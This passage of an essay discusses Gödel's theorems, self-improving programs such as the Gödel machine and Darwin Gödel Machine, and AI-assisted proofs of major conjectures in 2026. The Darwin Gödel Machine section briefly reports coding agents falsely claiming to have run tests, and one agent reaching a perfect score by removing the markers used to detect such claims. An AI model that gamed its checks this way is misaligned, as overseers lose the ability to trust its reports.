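2. Write a definition of truth for formulas up to that limit. By a theorem of Tarski's, no definition in Peano arithmetic covers all its formulas, but it has a separate definition for each limit.
3. Prove that every axiom in D is true by this definition and that every rule in D leads from truths to truths.
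4. Since 0 = 1 is not true by this definition, D does not end in 0 = 1.

Peano arithmetic proves that the recipe always works. Artemov calls the recipe together with this proof a selector proof, and says mathematicians use selector proofs all the time. For example, they show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial by giving a method that, for any pair, works out the product and proves it correct.

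One objection is that an inconsistent system could prove anything, including its own consistency. Artemov answers that the ordinary mathematical argument comes first, and that the formal version only confirms that the argument uses no assumptions outside Peano arithmetic.

He also discusses a much simpler recipe, which starts by checking whether D is a proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the recipe confirms this by calculation. If it is, the recipe uses the contradiction, from which anything follows, to prove that D is not a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that this recipe always works too, though the recipe gives no evidence of consistency. Artemov rules it out because it does not come from a genuine argument. He adds that Gödel's theorem needs a similar judgment, to exclude artificial consistency statements like Rosser's. The comparison is fair, but the need for such a judgment means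 that a machine can't reassure itself that it is consistent just by checking that it has a selector proof. It would also have to judge whether the argument behind the proof was good.

A selector proof shows that, for each D, Peano arithmetic proves that D is not a contradiction. A more serious difficulty is that a reasoner has to assume these proofs are correct to conclude that there is no contradiction, and for statements of this kind that is equivalent to assuming Cons(PA). Artemov avoids the assumption by never drawing the general conclusion. But a machine would need that conclusion to determine whether the search for a contradiction would ever halt, and Peano arithmetic still can't prove it. The point about unintended models doesn't help either, because it applies equally to Goldbach's conjecture, and nobody thinks Peano arithmetic's version of that conjecture is too strong because of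 the extra numbers.

Artemov's results show that a machine can check each of its own derivations, and he says that these results dismantle the argument of Lucas and Penrose. But Lucas needed only one truth that the machine cannot prove, and Artemov agrees that a consistent machine cannot prove its Gödelian consistency statement. A better answer to Lucas is still that people may not know whether the machine is consistent.

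Selector proofs don't help much with self-improvement. According to Artemov, Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each noticed that Peano arithmetic has no selector proof that Peano arithmetic plus Cons(PA) is consistent, so it can't verify even the first upgrade in Turing's sequence this way. Anton Freund, Fedor Pakhomov and Elijah Gadsby found that Peano arithmetic can verify some slightly stronger systems with selector proofs. $T_\omega$ can easily verify itself, because any derivation in $T_\omega$ uses only finitely many axioms and so belongs to some $T_n$, and Cons($T_n$) is an axiom of $T_\omega$.

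### The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. One part works on its tasks while another searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the computer, the program's own code, the available information about its surroundings, and a utility function, which scores possible outcomes.

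The machine searches for a proof that changing its code in a certain way now would give a higher expected score than leaving the code alone and searching for other changes. As soon as it finds one, it makes the change, which can affect any part of the code, including the proof search. Schmidhuber argued that every such change is the best available, given the axioms, because the machine has already compared it with continuing to search for a better one.

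Schmidhuber acknowledged that, by Gödel's theorem, the machine must ignore some good changes because it can't prove that they are good. The restriction on new axioms is particularly severe. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) quotes him as allowing the machine to replace its axioms only with "theorems derivable from the original axioms". A Gödel machine that started from Peano arithmetic might therefore become much faster at finding proofs, but it could never add Cons(PA) as an axiom. Löb's theorem is another obstacle, because the value of a new proof search often depends on whether its later proofs will be correct.

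Proving that a change to a complicated program will be useful is also extremely hard in practice. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces proof with testing. It starts with a coding agent, which is a language model plus a program that lets the model read and edit files and run commands. The agent edits its own program to produce a new agent, which the system then tests on programming tasks. The system keeps an archive of working agents and usually picks high scorers to modify next, but sometimes picks weaker ones because a poor design can lead to a good one several changes later.

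After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of faults in real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files and a way to compare several attempted solutions. The language model stayed the same, so the gains came from making better use of it.

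A change can pass tests even if no proof would justify it, but bad changes can pass too. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce how often the agents falsely claimed to have run software tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the experimenters used to detect those claims.

### How much information a closed program can gain

A limit on information also applies to a program that gets no input and uses no randomness. The complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits.

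Gregory Chaitin proved in the early 1970s that for every sound formal system there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above L. If it could do so for arbitrarily large L, you could write a program that searches for the first proof of the form "x has complexity above L" and then prints x. The program needs to contain only the system's axioms and rules, the number L and a few instructions, so for large L it is shorter than L bits. It would then print x, which is a contradiction, because a string with complexity above L cannot be printed by a program that short.

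Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who works on data compression, applied a similar idea to self-improvement. If a closed program rewrites itself n times, you can reproduce the final version from the original program and n. Writing n takes only about log₂ n bits, so a million rewrites add about 20 bits of complexity, plus a small constant. Roman Yampolskiy used this argument in his 2015 work on the limits of self-improving software. Hegelich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for any fixed architecture, and add that connecting finitely many such programs doesn't remove the limit. They think open-ended progress requires a group with a lasting external memory. But if the programs write everything in that memory, it is part of the closed system and the same limit applies.

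Shane Legg found a related limit on prediction in 2006. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can construct a sequence by always choosing the opposite of what the program predicts. The program gets every bit wrong, although the sequence is barely more complex than the program. So a program that can learn to predict every computable sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of roughly n or more. Such programs exist for every n. But by the same reasoning as in Chaitin's theorem, every formal system has a limit on n above which it cannot prove that any particular program can do this.

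These limits matter less than they seem to. A program of a few thousand bits can print every theorem of ZFC, given enough time, and those include nearly everything mathematicians have proved. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess. Its games against itself added very little information in Mahoney's sense, because a short program could reproduce the whole process if it also reproduced the random choices. AlphaZero improved through a huge amount of computation. Similarly, a closed program could become vastly better at finding proofs with hardly any increase in complexity.

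### Data, experiment and chance

Few real AI systems are closed. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text, and the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on such a model and on tasks that people wrote. A program can also measure the world. Mahoney's argument still works, but you need all the data as well as the number n to reproduce the final version, so its complexity can grow as fast as the data comes in.

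A reasoner can easily get around Chaitin's theorem by using randomness. It can toss a coin a million times, record the results as a string x, and add the axiom "x has complexity of at least 999,900 bits", which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Fewer than $2^{999{,}900}$ strings have a program shorter than 999,900 bits, so the chance that the axiom is false is below 1 in $2^{100}$.

These axioms are almost useless for proving anything else. Laurent Bienvenu and colleagues showed in *The Axiomatic Power of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2014) that if a statement chosen in advance has more than a negligible chance of becoming provable in this way, it was already provable without them. Random axioms may still make some proofs much shorter, if a widely believed conjecture about computational difficulty is true.

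Even a very small amount of the right information could greatly increase what a reasoner can settle. There are $101^{50}$ Turing machines with 25 states, including one that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. If you knew exactly how many of these machines halt, you could run them all until that many had halted. You would then know that the rest run forever, which would settle the conjecture. The number takes at most 333 bits to write down, less than a short sentence of English.

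Nobody knows of an experiment that would reveal the number. A program could guess it, but would have no general way to confirm a correct guess. If the guess was too low, another machine would eventually halt and show the mistake. If it was too high, the program would wait forever for a machine that never halts.

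## What AI systems proved in 2025 and 2026

The theorems that AI systems proved in 2025 and 2026 follow from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, so the systems needed none of the upgrades just described. People could in principle have found the same proofs. People may have missed them because the proofs took more work than anyone could do, or because nobody had the right idea. If the systems succeeded only by doing more work than people can, they would still be very useful, but their proofs would be weak evidence that they can match human insight.

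### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has only 43. People also already know the answers to these problems, and a system can reach a right answer without having a proof.

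Open problems were harder. In one test with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68 posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. AI might have solved more with a bigger budget. Erdős's problems range from famous ones to ones that hardly anyone has tried, so the count alone is a poor guide to how hard the two solved problems were.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model had resolved. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives nearly 2n pairs. With spacing 1/5, most points have 12 others at distance 1, because 3² + 4² = 5², and the count rises to nearly 6n. Even finer grids do slightly better, but Erdős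 conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any δ > 0, the count stays below $n^{1+\delta}$ once n is large enough. The disproof means that for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large n for which some arrangement has at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs.

This was the disproof described earlier, which applied existing tools to an area where they seem to be new. Connecting two areas counts as an idea, though a fairly modest one.

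In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). The conjecture dates from 1939 and is about maps that move each point to one whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. A counterexample is easy to check, because you only have to calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place. Mathematicians had verified this one by the next morning in London (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). We can't tell from the counterexample alone whether Claude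 found it through insight or a long search.

Also in July, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried more than 600 approaches, and all of them failed. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Sumner then encouraged it to take a leap of faith, and that Claude replied, "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder." Sumner and Claude turned to a more realistic goal, and Claude made a large advance on a related question about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the argument, and another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude on a version in Lean.

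James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine later confirmed the advance by a more intuitive route and went further. This is good evidence that an AI system can have a mathematical idea that experts find valuable. The system's persistence also helped, since few people would keep trying through 600 failures in a couple of weeks.

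### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, asks whether a fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly must always keep moving smoothly. A solver may choose a smooth outside force to show that it need not.

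On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can "blow up", meaning that the speed somewhere becomes infinite after a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. If all of them ran throughout the 88 hours, they did about a century of continuous work in total. OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared the staff's role to that of "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

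A dispute over credit had begun the night before. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted that he and Alpöge, working in a personal capacity, had proved a blow-up for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. He alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress the previous week and then used their method on the full problem. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck emphatically denied using their work. Bubeck said that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem independently by quite different means, although its Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to theirs.

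OpenAI acknowledged that it concentrated on Navier–Stokes after hearing that others were exploring similar research, but said it had not seen any of their work. Even if that is true, the rumour was useful, because knowing that experts think a problem is within reach is a good reason to devote a lot of computing power to it.

OpenAI published a Lean proof along with a paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check is no evidence that the paper's argument is correct.

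The approach, called forcing, came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. People supplied the target and the basic method and passed ideas between teams, while the agents did an enormous amount of work in a few days. The result looks more like the product of sustained work than of a new idea, although extending the method to a viscous fluid may have required ideas that outsiders have not yet identified. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own.

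### The October manuscripts and Yang–Mills

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. The company warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. According to Understanding AI, the manuscripts contained 706 significant results, and mathematicians now call the release "The Drop". Four mathematicians started a project to rewrite the manuscripts because many were hard to understand and had incomplete citations (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026, *oai-math-revised*). No group of people could have written 722 papers so quickly, but the number of papers doesn't show how many contain a new idea.

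Three more results followed on 26 October, including the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a proof of the Kakeya conjecture. The conjecture concerns sets that contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture says that in n-dimensional space it must still have dimension n. Mathematicians had already proved this for up to three dimensions, and OpenAI said that its proof covers any number of dimensions.

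The third result was a proof of half of another Millennium Prize Problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions are extremely accurate, but nobody had proved that the theory makes sense mathematically without approximations. OpenAI's model proved this part of the problem, called existence. The prize also requires a proof that the theory allows no massless particles, called the mass gap, and the model did not prove this.

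OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the 1,147-page proof before releasing it. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint, they had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponds to the actual problem. They published the Lean code but held back the written proof, saying "we do not claim to fully understand" it. Their verdict therefore rests on Lean and their reading of the formal statement, which is a good way to find out whether the theorem is true.

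The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle to finishing Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the machine's advantage here was its capacity for sustained work. Witten guessed that a proof of the mass gap was "pretty far off", because there is no comparable programme to finish.

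Forecasts of this kind did poorly in 2026. In October the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI together might prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050, according to the Hindustan Times article *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge released a proof of it ten days after the Yang–Mills committee gave its verdict.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

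$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

The sum has a finite value only when the real part of s is above 1, but a standard method extends the function to every other complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these other zeros have real part 1/2.

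The zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If you add log p for each prime p and each power of p up to X, the total is close to X. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the difference between the total and X never grows much faster than √X.

OpenAI's October manuscripts included two partial results, known as quasi-Riemann hypotheses. kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, explains that they confine the zeros to a strip rather than a line:

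| Result | Real part of the other zeros |
|---|---|
| Known since 1896 | between 0 and 1 |
| OpenAI's manuscript of 5 October | no more than 11/12 |
| OpenAI's manuscript of 30 September | no more than 7/8 |
| Riemann hypothesis | exactly 1/2 |

Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose earlier work with Maksym Radziwiłł contributed to the method, believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct but said it was too early to tell whether it would help with the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford had never expected to see even this much proved in his lifetime and called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

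#### Who contributed what

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November with a four-page note, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof starts from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 to prove an analogous statement in a simpler setting. To show that certain equations have few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions, so if each solution counts m times, there are at most d/m solutions.

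A repeated zero of a polynomial is a point where both the polynomial and its derivative are zero, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The new proof instead uses a chain of theta lifts, each of which replaces a repetition. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries.

Alpöge wrote that he chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and guided Claude to the corresponding case for whole numbers. Claude then suggested that the chain should contain √X lifts for the sum over primes up to X. Alpöge described this as one of tens of contributions that left him in awe, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

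The work took about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a determinant that OpenAI had announced, related to Stepanov's method, so he and Claude seem to have drawn on a rival company's AI results. It ends on 16 November with the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions.

By this account, the machine's advantage in the last stage was stamina and a new idea, a chain that gets longer as X increases, without which no amount of patience would have finished the proof. But most of the evidence for who did what is Alpöge's own word. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he published the day after the company floated on the stock market, although he said the cynical view of the timing was false. He also admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. His description of them came from a machine-written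 summary and "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

Alpöge's own contribution is also hard to measure. In the number theory blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Persiflage (2026) wondered how much of his success came from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power, and concluded that both surely played a part.

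#### How people checked it

Alpöge published no readable proof, only 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after checking four things:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people had reported this.
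- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The third check confirms that the theorem proved is the intended one. The certificate covers Riemann's original hypothesis but not the generalised one. A physics graduate student insisted that the code does not prove the hypothesis, but Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale*, reports that experts think everything has held up. The proof is now very unlikely to be wrong.

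Much of the 17-million-line Lean proof was unnecessary. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that Alpöge said the code was "full of garbage obviously", and that others soon shortened it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, less than half a per cent of the original. The original length therefore greatly exaggerates how much stamina the proof required, though 76,000 lines is still a very long argument.

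On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT, that explains one part of the proof. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) describes the note's central result, the fourth-power criterion. Holtz samples a weighted sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. She proves that if the average of these samples stays below a certain bound, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a zero off the line would make the sum swing above the bound. She does not prove that the average stays below the bound, so readers still need the Lean proof for that, including the chain of theta lifts.

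#### The prize and the rival proof

As of 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay Alpöge the $1 million. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules came from "a pre-AI era" (Forshaw 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). The rules also require two years of scrutiny before any payment, according to TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*.

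Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo appeared online, aiming to prove the hypothesis for a still larger family of functions. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, described the draft as "all human, with no AI" and asked mathematicians to check it. Masullo had worked on the problem for almost 12 years and planned to spend another year on the text. Within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* notes that page 522 still contains a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. The draft may contain valuable ideas, but it is not yet a proof, so it doesn't show that people would soon have settled the hypothesis without AI.

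### What these theorems mean for the Gödel arguments

Any theorem with a proof that Lean accepts follows from Lean's fixed axioms and rules. A program that printed every theorem of Lean's system would eventually have reached the Riemann hypothesis, and Lucas and Penrose never denied this. Their claim was about truths that a system can't prove, such as its Gödel sentence, so no theorem proved in Lean can test their claim.

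Human mathematicians' achievements don't support the claim either. Nearly all their theorems follow from ZFC, so a program could print those too.

People did have to judge Lean from outside to trust the Riemann proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. By Gödel's second theorem, a guarantee that covers all of Lean's logic must use an assumption that Lean lacks. Lucas could point out that people accepted this assumption without a proof in Lean, but a program with the right set-theoretic axioms can make the same assumption. People accept those axioms because they seem reasonable and have never led to a contradiction, which falls short of the certainty that Lucas's argument requires.

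The Riemann hypothesis also has the same logical form as a Gödel sentence. In 1984 Guy Robin proved that it is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of each whole number above 5,040, so a program could check these numbers one by one and halt if the inequality failed. kwnorton notes in *The Absurd Mathematician* that if the hypothesis were false, this search would eventually find a counterexample. The hypothesis is therefore equivalent to the claim that this program never halts, the kind of truth Penrose's first argument is about. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, and an AI system supplied what seem to be the decisive steps.

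This doesn't contradict Penrose's theorem, which gives no reason to expect that the computations a sound program misses include problems that mathematicians care about.

The results of 2026 refute some weaker claims. One is that AI can solve only the kind of problem people have already solved. Another is that research mathematics needs non-computational insight in practice, so machines would make little progress on its hardest problems. AI systems have found proofs of famous conjectures in weeks, while a blind search would have taken far too long.

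A defender of non-computational insight could reply that people took part in all the biggest successes. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's staff carried ideas between their agents. Perhaps those choices required insight that no program could have. That is possible, but it would give insight a much smaller role than Penrose did. In the August result, people supplied little more than a topic, some encouragement and checks at the end, and Maynard still thought the work contained a new idea.

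Penrose does not seem to have responded publicly to these proofs. He could accept all of them and still say that the systems lack understanding, since he never claimed that they could not prove a particular famous theorem.

To get closer to his claim, an AI system would have to go beyond the axioms people gave it. It might propose a new axiom, give reasons that set theorists found convincing, and use the axiom to settle a question that ZFC leaves open. That would show that a program can do what Gödel thought his ideal theorem-proving machine would leave to mathematicians. Penrose could still answer that the program has its own Gödel sentence, but he would then have to show that people can recognise that sentence as true.

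## Whether producing a proof amounts to insight

When Lean accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, nobody fully understood the argument, not even Alpöge. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent certain it was correct, but he told The New York Times, "We really wanted to know why it was true," Hindustan Times reports.

People who argue about such proofs often confuse the question of whether people have gained any insight from the proof with the question of whether the AI system had any insight when it found it. The answers could differ, because a brilliant mathematician can write a proof that nobody else can follow, and a blind search can find an elegant one.

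### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

Consider the formula for the sum of the first n whole numbers:

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

You can prove it by induction. It holds for n = 1. If it holds for n, then adding n + 1 to both sides gives

$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + (n+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2},$$

which is the formula for n + 1. This proof is complete, but you have to know the formula before you start, and it's hard to see where the formula comes from. Alternatively, write the numbers from 1 to n in a row, and write them again in reverse order underneath. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together add up to n(n + 1), and one row adds up to half of that. Lean would accept either proof, but most people find that only the pairing proof makes it clear why the formula is true.

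In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) recalls *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston. Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively" about mathematics, and that they don't have to meet a quota of theorems. He drew partly on his own career. As a young man he proved a string of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years most other people had left the field, although plenty of good problems remained. They thought he was solving all of its problems, and his papers hadn't taught them how he thought.

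Tao's complaint about the Riemann proof is similar. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said of Alpöge and Claude, according to The New Indian Express, and he compared their work to strip-mining. He had already warned that AI-assisted proofs lose the side benefits of slow human work. People who struggle towards a proof gain expertise, notice new research directions and record instructive dead ends, as The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* explains.

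This is a fair criticism of what people had gained from the proof by then, but it isn't evidence that Claude lacked insight. Thurston had plenty of insight, and his work still led other mathematicians to leave a field.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof has to be intelligible and shareable, and that the AI proofs are neither. An ordinary proof gives you a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle you can go through the argument yourself. They accept that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that a formal proof spells out every step. But someone who can't follow 17 million lines of Lean has to trust the software.

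On this definition, the Riemann code would become a proof once somebody understood it, even though the code had not changed. It seems simpler to call it a proof and add that it lacks something else mathematicians want. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a more modest claim before the Riemann proof existed. According to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, he said that he would not regard an enormous Lean proof that nobody could read as a proof of the hypothesis for him, which leaves open whether it is a proof for someone else.

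### Proof first, understanding later

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote on 23 November that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things". He tells his students that understanding is the goal. Even so, he defended Alpöge against Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Calegari used the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In his view, Alpöge had found the right volume and had never claimed to be its author in the usual way. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari added, according to Hindustan Times.

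The image makes finding the proof sound too easy. Even the shortest version of the code has 76,000 lines. If a line averages 50 characters and there are 100 characters to choose from, the library has $10^{7{,}600{,}000}$ books of that length, and nobody could find the right one by browsing. Alpöge and Claude must have had very good information about where to look. It is harder to say whether Claude's share of that information amounted to grasping why the hypothesis is true.

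Litt gave two reasons why people might fail to understand a proof: its author might have explained it badly, or it might be too complicated for anyone to read in a lifetime. In both cases, a more capable mind could still understand the argument. A reasoner that could keep all 76,000 lines in view might see them as one idea, much as people see the pairing of 1 with n, 2 with n − 1 and so on. If McGinn is right about cognitive closure, people might never understand some such arguments.

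Chess offers a partial precedent. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, points out that a neural network can beat grandmasters even though no human can look at its matrices and say what chess insight it uses. Because the network wins, people have good reason to credit it with better judgment than their own. But an argument that is hard to read isn't necessarily deep, since it may just contain a pointless detour of a million lines.

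### Penrose on awareness and physics

Penrose's objection is more fundamental, since he denies that a computer could understand a proof however well it performed. In *Shadows of the Mind* he held that intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. He got from there to physics in four steps:

1. By Gödel's theorem, mathematicians' understanding lets them do something that no computation can do.
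2. Understanding requires awareness, so awareness must involve something that is not computable.
3. Awareness depends on the brain, so some physical process in the brain is not computable.
4. Computers can simulate the known laws of physics as closely as we like, apart from random outcomes. So the process must follow laws that no one has discovered yet.

He looked for these laws in a gap in quantum theory. An object can be in a combination of two positions at once, but a measurement always finds it in one of them, and physicists disagree about how this happens. Penrose proposed that gravity ends the combination by itself, after a time of roughly

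$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E}.$$

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is the energy it would take to move one copy of the object out of the other's gravitational field. E is larger for heavier objects, so their combinations end sooner. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, Penrose suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons, and produces moments of awareness. He also supposed that the outcome is non-computable rather than random, but he has no equation that implies this.

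Many physicists doubt that such combinations could last long enough in a warm brain. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that they would break down in microtubules within about $10^{-13}$ seconds, whereas thoughts take at least a few thousandths of a second. Hameroff and two colleagues replied with an estimate of $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds and suggested ways the brain might extend that time.

The more serious objection is that the first step needs one of Penrose's two Gödel arguments, and neither establishes it. Without that step, there is no reason to think that awareness does anything non-computable, even if it depends on quantum effects. Standard quantum computers use such effects and can't compute any function that a classical computer can't. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists the claim that consciousness requires a non-computable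 ability and the claim that it depends on quantum properties as separate objections to digital consciousness.

Whether a machine is aware is also a separate question from what it can prove. Penrose described, and rejected, the view that a computer could imitate everything an aware brain does without being aware. Such a computer could prove every theorem that people can, but by Penrose's definition it would understand none of them. So the Riemann proof is no evidence that Claude is aware, and a lack of awareness would be no reason to expect any particular theorem to be beyond Claude.

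Having a mathematical idea probably doesn't always involve awareness, either. Henri Poincaré described how a key idea came to him as he stepped onto a bus, with nothing in his previous thoughts to prepare for it. Penrose answered that ideas may arise unconsciously, but that judging them is largely a conscious activity. Lean now does part of the judging by checking proofs, though it can't assess whether an idea is promising.

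### Tests that do not ask about consciousness

We can test for insight without settling any of this. A student who had really understood the pairing argument could do several things:

- Use it to replace a longer proof.
- Carry it to a new problem. The sum 3 + 7 + 11 + … + 99 has 25 columns of 102, so it is 25 × 102 / 2 = 1,275.
- Ask which lists it works for, and notice that it fails for 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.
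- Introduce a concept for the lists where it works, namely those with equal gaps.
- Explain it to someone else.

A program could pass any one of these by luck or from memory. If it kept passing all five on new problems, we would have no practical reason to deny that it had insight.

#### Shorter proofs

Five days after Alpöge's announcement, his colleague Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic published the two shorter versions of the Riemann code, made with Claude's help. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that one prioritizes readability and the other compactness. The reduction is impressive, but much of it may have been tidying, since you can delete steps that a proof never uses without understanding the ones it does.

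OpenAI's paper on a quasi-Riemann hypothesis was 49 pages long. A few weeks later, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise its argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. A summary can leave out details that experts can fill in, so it is not a complete proof. But writing one requires knowing which idea makes the argument work, which is closer to what the test is meant to measure.

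#### New problems

AI systems have done best at applying ideas to new problems, as in the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. By Alpöge's account, the Riemann proof is another example, though he helped Claude by picking the target beforehand. In the letter that thezvi quotes, Alpöge also says he expects the method to extend to an even wider family of functions.

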